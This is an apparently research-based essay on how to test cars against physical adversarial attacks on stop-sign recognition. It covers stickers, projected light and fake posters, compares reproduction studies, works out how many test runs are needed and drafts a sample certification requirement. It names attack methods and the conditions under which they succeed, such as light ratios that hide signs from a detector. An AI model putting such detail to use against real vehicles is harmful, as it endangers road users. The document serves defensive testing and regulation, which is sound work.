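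If a sticker hides a stop sign from one car, that car should fail even if the attack doesn't transfer to any other car. Wang, Xie and colleagues' results on production cars were repeatable, as far as one can tell from three runs per combination, but the attacks hardly transferred.

### The GRAPHITE study of 2023

*GRAPHITE* (2020), by Feng and colleagues, describes a method that designs stickers automatically. The white-box version starts with a pattern that covers the whole image and optimises it until it works in at least 80% of 100 simulated views. It then cuts away the parts that contribute least and optimises again, repeating these two steps until it can no longer reach 80%. Feng and colleagues tried it on 90 pairs of traffic signs, each made up of a real sign and the sign that the attack should make the classifier report instead.

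In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote their own version of the software and tested it with the same data and classifier.

| Software | Simulated views in the test | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Same kind as in the design | 77.5% |
| Re-implementation | Same kind as in the design | 75.4% |
| Re-implementation | None, only the unaltered view | 68.4% |
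| Re-implementation | A different set | 55.0% |

The first two figures agree well partly because the method's stopping rule leaves any working version near 80% for the pairs it can attack. In the original experiment, 84 of the 90 pairs reached the threshold, with an average of 80.6%, so the other six must have averaged about 35%. Comparing the sticker area that each version needs to reach 80% would be a stricter check.

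The test conditions changed, so the drop to 55.0% is not a failure to reproduce the result. Hamon and Junklewitz suspect that the method fits its patterns too closely to the views it was designed with. Two laboratories that each choose their own "realistic" views could therefore get results 20 percentage points apart with the same pattern and classifier. The test procedure has to include the exact list of views, or the code and random seed that generate it.

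In another simulation, the average success rate was 70% without any shift in colour or perspective. It fell to 54% when the image was darker, 35% when it was brighter and 23% when the perspective changed. It was between 7% and 18% when all these kinds of shift were combined and the sticker itself was rotated by 5° and changed in hue.

Hamon and Junklewitz then printed patterns on ordinary A4 paper and stuck them on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. A slight shift in camera angle was enough to change the classifier's output, while lighting mattered less. They concluded that they could not establish a stable process for making such stickers in the time they had. The GRAPHITE paper omitted some settings, and Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix faults in the published code. They gave examples of the physical results rather than success rates, so their study doesn't measure how unstable the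 attack was.

The attack succeeded much more often in the original field tests. Feng and colleagues took five photographs from each of 14 positions, in three kinds of lighting, and two of their designs worked in 86% to 100% of the photographs. But they used the black-box version of the method and started from a photograph of the sign they planned to attack. The two studies therefore tested different stickers on different signs, and their results don't contradict each other.

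A third design by Feng and colleagues worked in 80% of simulated views, 56% of indoor photographs and none of the outdoor ones. They traced much of the failure to a patch of pure blue. Their simulation varied the lighting by raising each colour value, from 0 to 1, to a power. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so pure blue (0, 0, 1) looked the same in every simulated light. The printer reproduced that blue poorly, and sunlight changed it further. Digitally darkening the outdoor photographs raised the success rate from 0% to 53%.

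Methods have improved since then. Pavlitska and colleagues published the code for their comparison of sign classifiers. Ma and colleagues filmed their posters with a camera that matched the focal length and resolution of those in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, and reported success by distance, angle and light. Some researchers now measure what their printer can reproduce before they design the pattern. However, Ji and colleagues still used A4 prints much smaller than real signs in 2025. The 2023 result is therefore best read as evidence of how hard it was to rebuild one 2020 method, and a current laboratory could probably do better. Measuring reproducibility directly would require two laboratories to test the same vehicle with the same print, and none of these studies did that.

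### Three attacks without public code

Wang, Xie and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks they used on production cars because nobody had published the code. They followed the papers closely, consulted the original researchers, and used the same substitute models and distances.

| Attack | Original paper | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

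Two of the reproduced attacks were within three percentage points of the original, but SIB became 24 points stronger. Wang, Xie and colleagues think the most likely causes are differences in the optimiser's settings and in the photographs they used to make the patterns robust. For certification, a stronger copy is as much of a problem as a weaker one, because a vehicle could pass with the original attack and fail with the copy. A requirement that names an attack and cites the paper must therefore also include either the finished pattern or the complete code and settings.

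### What to control and what to record

Even a finished pattern never produces exactly the same image twice. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared pictures that three cameras took of the same scene in quick succession. On one camera, about 72% of the pixels differed between consecutive pictures, by up to 96 brightness steps out of 255. Laboratories should therefore compare success rates and verdicts rather than images.

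Printing can change a pattern considerably. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed stickers for vehicle roofs to fool cameras looking down from the air. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. Half the colours were off by more than 14.4 on a newer version of the ΔE scale, and on average the printed colours were 46% less saturated than the requested ones. Two laboratories with different printers could therefore produce visibly different stickers from the same file.

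*TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, describes another way to calibrate colour. The researchers photograph a printed colour board and train a small network to predict how the camera will record each digital colour. This corrects for the printer, camera and lighting at once, but may not work for another camera or time of day. A scanned chart is better for checking that two prints match.

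Changing the optimiser's random seed can reverse a conclusion. Shrestha and colleagues compared a pattern limited to the colours their printer could reproduce with one that used evenly spaced digital colours. In a single run, the printable pattern was stronger against all six networks of one type. When they repeated the comparison with three seeds, the advantage was clear for only three of the six networks and reversed for one.

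Software faults can be hard to notice. Shrestha and colleagues found four that produced plausible wrong values instead of error messages, including a sticker size that the program took from a settings file instead of the actual pattern. In another case, a white-box attack fooled a network only 0.5% of the time, about as often as an ordinary decal. After they changed the optimiser, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. Anyone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the network was immune.

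They also assembled a frame of position markers incorrectly, so they could not use it to calculate the camera's distance. Instead, they calculated the distance from the known length of the vehicle in the picture. Testers can check distance the same way with a road sign of known width.

The table lists controls for the main sources of variation.

| Source | How to control it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
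| Printer and paper | Print all copies in one batch on the specified material | Printer, ink, settings, material and batch |
| Colour | Reject prints that differ from a reference print by more than a set ΔE | Measured colour chart, before and after the test |
| Mounting error | Use a template, with a tolerance in millimetres and degrees | Position and rotation of each piece |
| Camera exposure | Use the vehicle's own camera in its normal mode, behind a clean windscreen | Exposure time and gain for each frame |
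| Light | Set a range in lux for the sign and the road | Lux before and after each run, and the sun's height and direction |
| Software version | Block updates to the vehicle and the optimiser during the test | Version numbers and a checksum of the pattern file |
| Random seeds | Optimise with several seeds and test the strongest pattern | Every seed and its result |

Not every test condition needs a tight limit. A laboratory could find out which ones matter by varying one at a time. For example, it could remount the same sticker before each of ten runs and compare the spread in results with that of ten runs in which the sticker was left in place.

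### How many runs

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

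So an attack that fails three times out of three might still work more than half the time. This applies to each of the 28 combinations in which Wang, Xie and colleagues saw no success on the production cars. They write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results did not vary, but the bound above doesn't require variation. By the same reasoning, the two attacks that worked three times out of three each have a success rate of at least 37%, with 95% confidence.

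Showing that an attack's success rate is below 5% takes 59 runs if none succeed and 93 if one does. Fixing the number of runs and the number of allowed successes in advance stops a laboratory from adding runs until the result looks good.

These figures apply to one attack under one set of conditions. After 59 failures with one sticker at one speed in one kind of light, the tester knows little about another pattern or the same pattern at dusk. Showing that the rate is below 5% in each of ten conditions, with 95% confidence in all ten statements together, takes 104 runs per condition, or 1,040 in total.

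The runs also have to be independent. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on model cars and took 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, within the range of altitudes they had simulated. The attack never worked, which gives an upper bound of 13.3% on its success rate. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so 21 pairs were too few to show whether printing had weakened the attack. They estimate that this would take about 100 pairs. The 13.3% bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position always have the same outcome, there are only seven independent trials and the bound is 35%. Similarly, 59 drives past one print don't measure how much results vary between prints.

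Track time limits the number of runs, though perhaps less than it seems. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs, or about three minutes per run. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. At three minutes per run, however, 59 runs with a single attack would take about three hours. A laboratory could also spread the runs over several days, at the same hour each day, to help average out differences in the weather.

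Comparing two laboratories also takes many runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 30 runs at one laboratory and 9 of 30 at another. Even if the true success rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. With 30 runs each, the laboratories would therefore detect only large differences in success rate.

### Stored reference patches

A testing body could optimise a set of patterns once, print them in one batch and send copies to every laboratory. This would remove the optimiser, its settings and its random seeds as sources of variation, so any remaining differences in results would come from the mounting, the light, the vehicle or chance. Laboratories could also use the set to check their own procedures by testing the same vehicle in turn.

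Stored patches are less useful for judging how robust a vehicle is. Patterns made for other models often fail, as the production-car tests found, so a new vehicle might pass without being robust. A manufacturer could also train its network on the published patches. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, trained a detector called DINO on images with patches. It then missed or misread 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. They suspect the detector had overfitted to some of the patches, perhaps learning to treat a patch as evidence of a sign.

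One solution is to compare laboratories using stored patches, but test each vehicle using a new search with a stated budget. The laboratory would then keep the strongest pattern from that search so that others can repeat the test with exactly the same print.

### Rendering patches on real photographs

Digital tests avoid most of the variation between runs. *PADetBench* (2024) uses simulation to compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, because it is hard to photograph different attacks under identical conditions. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs a real scene and tests one fixed patch in it while changing the view in controlled steps. This is closer to a vehicle test, in which the sticker stays the same as the vehicle approaches.

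The REAP benchmark (Hingun et al., 2022) adds a patch to real street photographs and changes nothing else. Hingun and colleagues prepared 14,651 road signs in 8,433 photographs from around the world. For each sign, they used four points on its outline to calculate how to tilt and scale the patch. They then compared the sign's pixel values with those of a clean digital sign to find a contrast α and a brightness β, and changed each patch value P to αP + β. The paper's appendix reports that a full evaluation takes at most about five hours on one graphics processor.

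They specified patches in inches, which suits a physical requirement. The three sizes cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the face of the 91.5 cm stop sign they assumed. The table shows the share of all signs that three ordinary detectors missed or misread. The attacker knew the detector and designed one patch for each type of sign.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
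| 10 × 10 inches (25 × 25 cm) | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches (25 × 51 cm) | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

These figures include the effect of simply covering part of the sign, so they need the same plain-patch control as a track test. The sizes are also approximate, because the photographs don't contain enough information to measure the signs. Stop signs in the US can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, and a 10-inch square covers about 21% of the smallest but only 5% of the largest.

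Hingun and colleagues compared realistic rendering on real photographs with a simpler test that pastes a digital sign onto random backgrounds, using 11 groups of signs. With the smallest patch, the attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded 73% of the time in the simpler test but 39% on the real photographs. The simpler test also didn't reliably predict which signs were easiest to attack. Lighting affected the results more than geometry did. Without the lighting correction, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

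There is less evidence that this rendering predicts physical results. Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, then rendered the same patch onto the photographs that lacked it. With the best method, the rendered pixel values differed from the real ones by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 28 of 255 brightness steps. This test measures how similar the pictures look, but it doesn't check whether the detector makes the same mistakes on both. An average error of 28 steps may be harmless, but optimised changes of 8 steps are enough to fool many networks, so similar pictures don't guarantee similar detector results. The rendering also uses a single α and β for each sign, so it can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign or a patch of glare.

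Rendering is therefore a good way to choose which patterns and views to try on the track, but it can't yet replace the track test. To check how well rendering predicts physical results, a laboratory could photograph, say, 20 printed patches from 50 positions each, render the same 1,000 views, and count how often the detector gives the same result for the photograph and the rendering. It would need a separate count for views in which the physical attack worked, because if the attack rarely works, renderings that always predict failure would match most of the photographs.

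## A complete requirement for a stop sign, worked through

The closest official precedent for such a requirement is *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), a project in which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) worked with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT on audit requirements for AI in vehicles. Alagarswamy and colleagues report that the team wrote 50 generic requirements and graded how strongly each applies at the four risk levels of ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard. For each requirement, an auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the test procedure, and then gives a verdict.

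The team tried this on a network that classifies cropped pictures of German traffic signs. Requirement 7 reads "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error", which is no easier to test than "shall be robust". The auditors made it testable by requiring more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) reports that the network normally exceeded 99% but failed in simulated rain, where it classified 2,031 of 2,580 pictures correctly (79%). It also failed when the auditors replaced the rain with a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, which reduced accuracy to 21%.

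The three steps work well, but the trial shows how much depends on the justification. The 90% came from a judgement about how reliable a driver aid should be in German rain, and the auditors applied it unchanged to the attack. If 0.3 is an L∞ limit, as is usual with PGD, each pixel value could move by about 77 of 255 brightness steps. Wu and colleagues could not train a usable classifier at 32 steps, so perhaps no network could have passed. Alagarswamy and colleagues say their values are only examples and need a rationale from domain experts, and they consider physical attacks more important to test.

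### What the follow-up projects specified

The successor project, AIMobilityAudit, was due to run until September 2024 and produce concrete test criteria, according to B2B Cyber Security. Von Twickel lists other aims, including auditing industry-grade systems and writing a technical guideline for vehicle approval. In January 2025, BSI presented its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated vehicles, probably as a result of this work. The title suggests a method for deriving requirements, which may leave the numbers to whoever applies it.

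PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, designed an approval process for driverless transport systems. *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, by Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, limits the evaluator's effort rather than the size of the attack. The evaluator surveys known attacks on comparable AI functions and tries them within the resource limits of a French security certificate, for which experts have 25 days to test a product. The developer helps by arguing which attacks could apply. This keeps the cost predictable, but two evaluators could test stickers of quite different sizes in their 25 days.

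*Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues) requires the supplier to characterise the impact of adversarial attacks on each AI component. Its requirements do not specify a sticker area, illuminance or lamp power. The German steps and the French effort limit are still a good basis for a complete requirement, once someone adds the physical quantities.

### The requirement

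The example is a car that automatically stops at stop signs on urban roads, at up to 48 km/h, on dry asphalt, in daylight and at dusk. Misreading a sign could kill someone, so the impact is severe.

*In the listed conditions, the vehicle shall stop before the line at a 75 cm stop sign that an attacker has altered within the listed limits. It shall not display, store or brake for a stop sign where there is only a fake within those limits.*

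All the numbers in the next two tables are illustrative. The limits on the attacker are:

| Threat parameter | Limit | Reason | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area ratio | At most 10% of the sign face (0.047 m²) | The car must recognise a sign with this much dirt on it anyway | Scales and a reference square of the same sheet |
| Pieces | Each at least 2.6 cm wide | One pixel at 43 m, the gentle braking distance, for a 1,663-pixel reference camera | Callipers |
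| Placement | Anywhere except on the lettering; within 5 mm of the design | People can still read the sign; 5 mm is a third of a pixel at 26 m | Template and ruler |
| Material | Black and white vinyl, matt or retroreflective | Anyone can buy it, and another laboratory can match it | Colorimeter and retroreflectometer |
| Added visible light | At most 800 lux at the brightest point, from the verge 7.5 m in front of the sign | Within reach of a $3,200 projector | Lux meter, with the projector on and off |
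| Duration of light on a real sign | At most 5 s | An approach from 60 m at 48 km/h takes 4.5 s | Photodiode and data logger |
| Fake sign | A poster of up to 0.36 m², or a projected image for up to 0.5 s | Posters of this size fooled production cars; 0.5 s of a fake sign stopped one | Tape measure, photodiode |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | Feasible enough to matter when the impact is severe | Record of the files the tester received |
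| Search effort | 20 working days for printed patterns, 5 for light | Keeps both attacks within 24 attack-potential points | Log of days, queries and computing time |

The conditions come from the operational design domain:

| Condition | Range | Reason | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | From 60 m to the stop line | The car first detects a clean sign at 60 m and must recognise it by 26 m | Satellite positioning |
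| Viewing angle | Up to 26° | A sign 4 to 10 m to the side, seen from 26 m or more, with 5° of mounting error | Tape measure and angle gauge |
| Illuminance on the sign | 120 to 80,000 lux, with dipped headlights below 1,000 lux | The car may drive by day and at dusk | Lux meter held flat against the sign |
| Speed | 15 to 48 km/h, within 1 km/h | Hiding attacks are hardest to withstand at high speed; a fake stays in view longer at low speed | Satellite speed logger |

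The requirement excludes any poster that more than 20% of a panel would call a real stop sign, because otherwise the most effective poster would be a copy of one. It also excludes lasers and infrared light, assuming the camera showed no response when checked with a plain infrared lamp.

These reasons differ in strength. The piece width and the placement tolerance follow from geometry, so another engineer with the same reference camera would get the same values. The 800 lux depends on the projector prices Lovisotto and colleagues found in 2020. The 10% is a policy decision about dirt on signs that no measurement can replace.

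Limits have to be set in combination, because how much search time the test should allow depends on what else the attack needs. A white-box sticker attack by an expert with a month to search scores 18 points on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale. A light attack by the same expert, also with a month and the car's own model, needs a specialised projector and a spot on the verge at dusk. It scores 25, one point more than the test has to cover for a severe impact. Cutting the search to a week lowers the score to 22, so the light attack gets five working days. The two searches together take 25 days, which is as long as the French certificate allows for a whole product. An evaluator who had 25 days to cover every function of a car would have to search far less thoroughly.

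### Counting the test matrix

Driving the whole approach covers the distances, but the tester still has to choose values for the other conditions. A modest selection is three speeds (15, 30 and 48 km/h), four light levels (120, 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 lux), two sign positions (4 and 10 m to the side) and three sign rotations (−5°, 0° and 5°). That makes 72 combinations for each version of an attack.

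| Attack | Versions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers that hide the sign | 5 patterns in 2 materials | 720 |
| Projection that hides the sign | 5 patterns | 360 |
| Poster of a fake sign | 5 patterns | 360 |
| Briefly projected fake sign | 3 durations | 216 |
| Total | | 1,656 |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for one combination is below 5%, the tester needs 59 approaches without a failure, so testing all 1,656 combinations takes 97,704 approaches. At three minutes each, that is 611 eight-hour days for one software version. To be 95% confident about all the combinations at once, the tester would need 203 approaches for each, or about 336,000 in total.

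The light makes the schedule even worse. On a clear evening, daylight drops from 150 to 100 lux in a few minutes, which leaves time for one or two approaches at the lowest light level. The tester would need a large hall with controllable lamps, or several weeks of evenings for a single combination.

### From 1,656 combinations to a week on the track

A simulator can run all 1,656 combinations and rank them by how close the car comes to failing. The track runs then concentrate on the worst ones:

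| Stage on the track | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Drive the 20 worst combinations and 10 random ones, 3 times each | 90 |
| For each of the 4 attacks, try 10 small changes around the worst case, 3 times each | 120 |
| Repeat the worst case for each attack 59 times | 236 |
| Drive 20 controls for each attack, with clean signs, plain patches or unoptimised posters | 80 |
| Total | 526 |

This takes about 26 hours of driving, or roughly a week with time for mounting signs and changing the light.

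Three approaches are too few to find a rare failure, so during the search the tester should also record the distance at which the car first accepts the sign. A car that accepts a clean sign at 58 m and an altered one at 31 m has stopped in time both times, but the shorter distance is a reason to test similar alterations next.

The ten random combinations check the simulator. If the car does worse in them than in the 20 that the simulator ranked worst, the ranking is unreliable and the tester has to search more on the track. Régnier and colleagues ask for a similar check, in which the evaluator reports the share of the test space that track tests cover and the correlation between simulated and real behaviour. In this example, the first stage covers 30 of 1,656 combinations, or 1.8%. Régnier and colleagues also want the evaluator to use a test-control program that is independent of the supplier's,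 so that a fault in one program can't hide the same failure in both the supplier's and the evaluator's tests.

### Pass criteria

The BSI trial measured accuracy on pictures. Tehrani (2024) cites an earlier argument that nothing yet links a whole system's safety requirements to performance guarantees for its components, especially in perception. Until that link exists, the test verdict has to depend on what the car does.

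For hiding attacks, the car passes if it stops before the line in all 59 approaches without braking harder than 7 m/s². For appearing attacks, it passes if in all 59 approaches it shows no stop symbol and brakes no more than it does on the same road without the fake sign. It must also not store the fake, which the tester checks by removing it and driving past again. Both criteria are needed because a car that stops at every junction would pass every hiding test. The results count only if the car also stops in every control run with a clean sign.

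The 5% limit on the failure rate is another illustrative choice, and it may seem lax. A stricter authority could set the limit at 1%, which would require 299 approaches. Régnier and colleagues cite a calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. That calculation uses the same statistics as the 59 approaches, but it describes ordinary traffic. It can't be used to set the limit here because nobody knows how often attackers alter stop signs, so there is no way to convert a failure rate under attack into deaths per mile.

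### One design that fails and one that passes

Suppose a car's camera takes 30 frames a second and its software accepts a stop sign after six detections in a row. With the worst sticker on the sign, the detector finds it in 60% of frames. At 48 km/h, the camera takes 76 frames as the car goes from 60 m to 26 m from the sign. If detections are independent from frame to frame, the software fails to get six in a row in 21% of approaches, so the tester can expect about 12 or 13 failures in 59 approaches.

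The manufacturer could fix this by accepting a sign after only two detections in a row. The car would then almost never miss the altered sign, but it would be more likely to accept a poster as a stop sign. Suppose the detector reports a stop sign in 10% of frames showing the worst poster, which stays within range for 30 m. At 15 km/h the car records 216 frames over that distance, and the chance of two false detections in a row is 86%.

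A better design keeps the rule of six and improves the detector, for example by training it on images of signs with stickers, until it finds the altered sign in 90% of frames.

| Design | Misses the altered sign | Accepts the fake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of frames, six in a row | 21% of approaches | 0.02% | Fails |
| 60% of frames, two in a row | Almost never | 86% | Fails |
| 90% of frames, six in a row | Almost never | 0.02% | Passes |

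Real misses tend to cluster, so the track results could be worse for the first design and possibly for the third. The comparison also covers only stickers and posters. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* warns that optical sensors treat signs on walls and electronic billboards like metal ones, and that the AI needs context to tell them apart. A projected copy of a real sign might appear for half a second, or 15 consecutive frames. The third design would accept it and fail the complete requirement unless it also checked, for example, whether the sign stands on a post.

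### When the limits should change

A stronger attack may require a new limit only if it exceeds the current ones. If a researcher publishes a black and white pattern that covers 9% of the sign and fools an approved car, the attack is within the limits and the search was too weak to find it. The authority should add the new method to the search and retest the car. If the pattern covers 12%, it exceeds the limits, so the car has still met its requirement. The authority then has to decide whether cars should withstand a pattern that large.

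Cheaper equipment changes the limits. Suppose a projector of the same class becomes three times as bright, so the limit rises from 800 to 2,400 lux. In ambient light of 1,000 lux, the ratio of added to ambient light rises from 0.8 to 2.4. Lovisotto and colleagues tested no ratio as low as 0.8, but at a ratio close to 2.4 their projections almost always hid the sign from YOLOv3. A light level that was harmless under the old limit could become the worst case, so the tester has to repeat the search as well as the final runs.

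PRISSMA offers a timetable for such reviews. Bannour and colleagues propose certificates that last five years, with the developer reporting monthly on new vulnerabilities. When a certificate expires, the evaluator looks for weaknesses again and can extend it by two years if the product hasn't changed. A certificate covers one software version, and after an update the evaluator repeats only the tests that the change could affect. For an update to perception, those tests should include at least the simulation and the 59 approaches in each worst case, because retraining can change the network's response to any pattern.

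New limits are harder to apply to older cars. The vehicle cybersecurity definitions on EUR-Lex include a phase that ends only when no vehicle of a type remains in operation. A car approved under the 800 lux limit may still be on the road when projectors are ten times as bright. New limits could apply to new models at once, while manufacturers could test older cars against them and report the results. If a car fails, an update could improve the detector or disable the function at dusk.

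### Who could own the limits

The UN working party is an obvious candidate, since its rules shape vehicle approval in many countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* records that the working party has already received the BSI guideline and, in the same month, a French paper on certifying transport systems that contain AI. The French paper's title closely matches that of the PRISSMA white paper by Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues (2024), *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes*. But the UN works slowly. Draft amendments to its rules on automated driving are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* shows that the UN's separate group on AI was still working on definitions and collecting use cases in January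 2026, and that Canada's representative warned against considering regulation mature enough.

National bodies could act faster. Bannour and colleagues suggest that the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the vehicle-testing company UTAC or the national type-approval centre could own the French scheme. STRMTG, a French transport-safety agency, already develops standards for demonstrating safety and accredits the organisations that assess automated transport. In Germany, BSI has the most relevant experience. usd's *A5* (2026) describes BSI's newest audit framework, which covers AI systems in general, so a limit in lux would fit better in a separate automotive guideline.

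It seems best to split the work between the UN and national agencies. The UN rules could fix the list of parameters, the measuring methods and the pass criteria, which should rarely change. A national agency, or several together, could publish the numbers each year, along with the equipment catalogue they are based on. Carmakers should contribute data on costs and cameras but not set the limits, because each would have a reason to prefer limits its own cars already meet. The agency would also keep its newest test patterns secret until after the tests. Régnier and colleagues already demand this for evaluation data, so that suppliers can't train their systems to pass.
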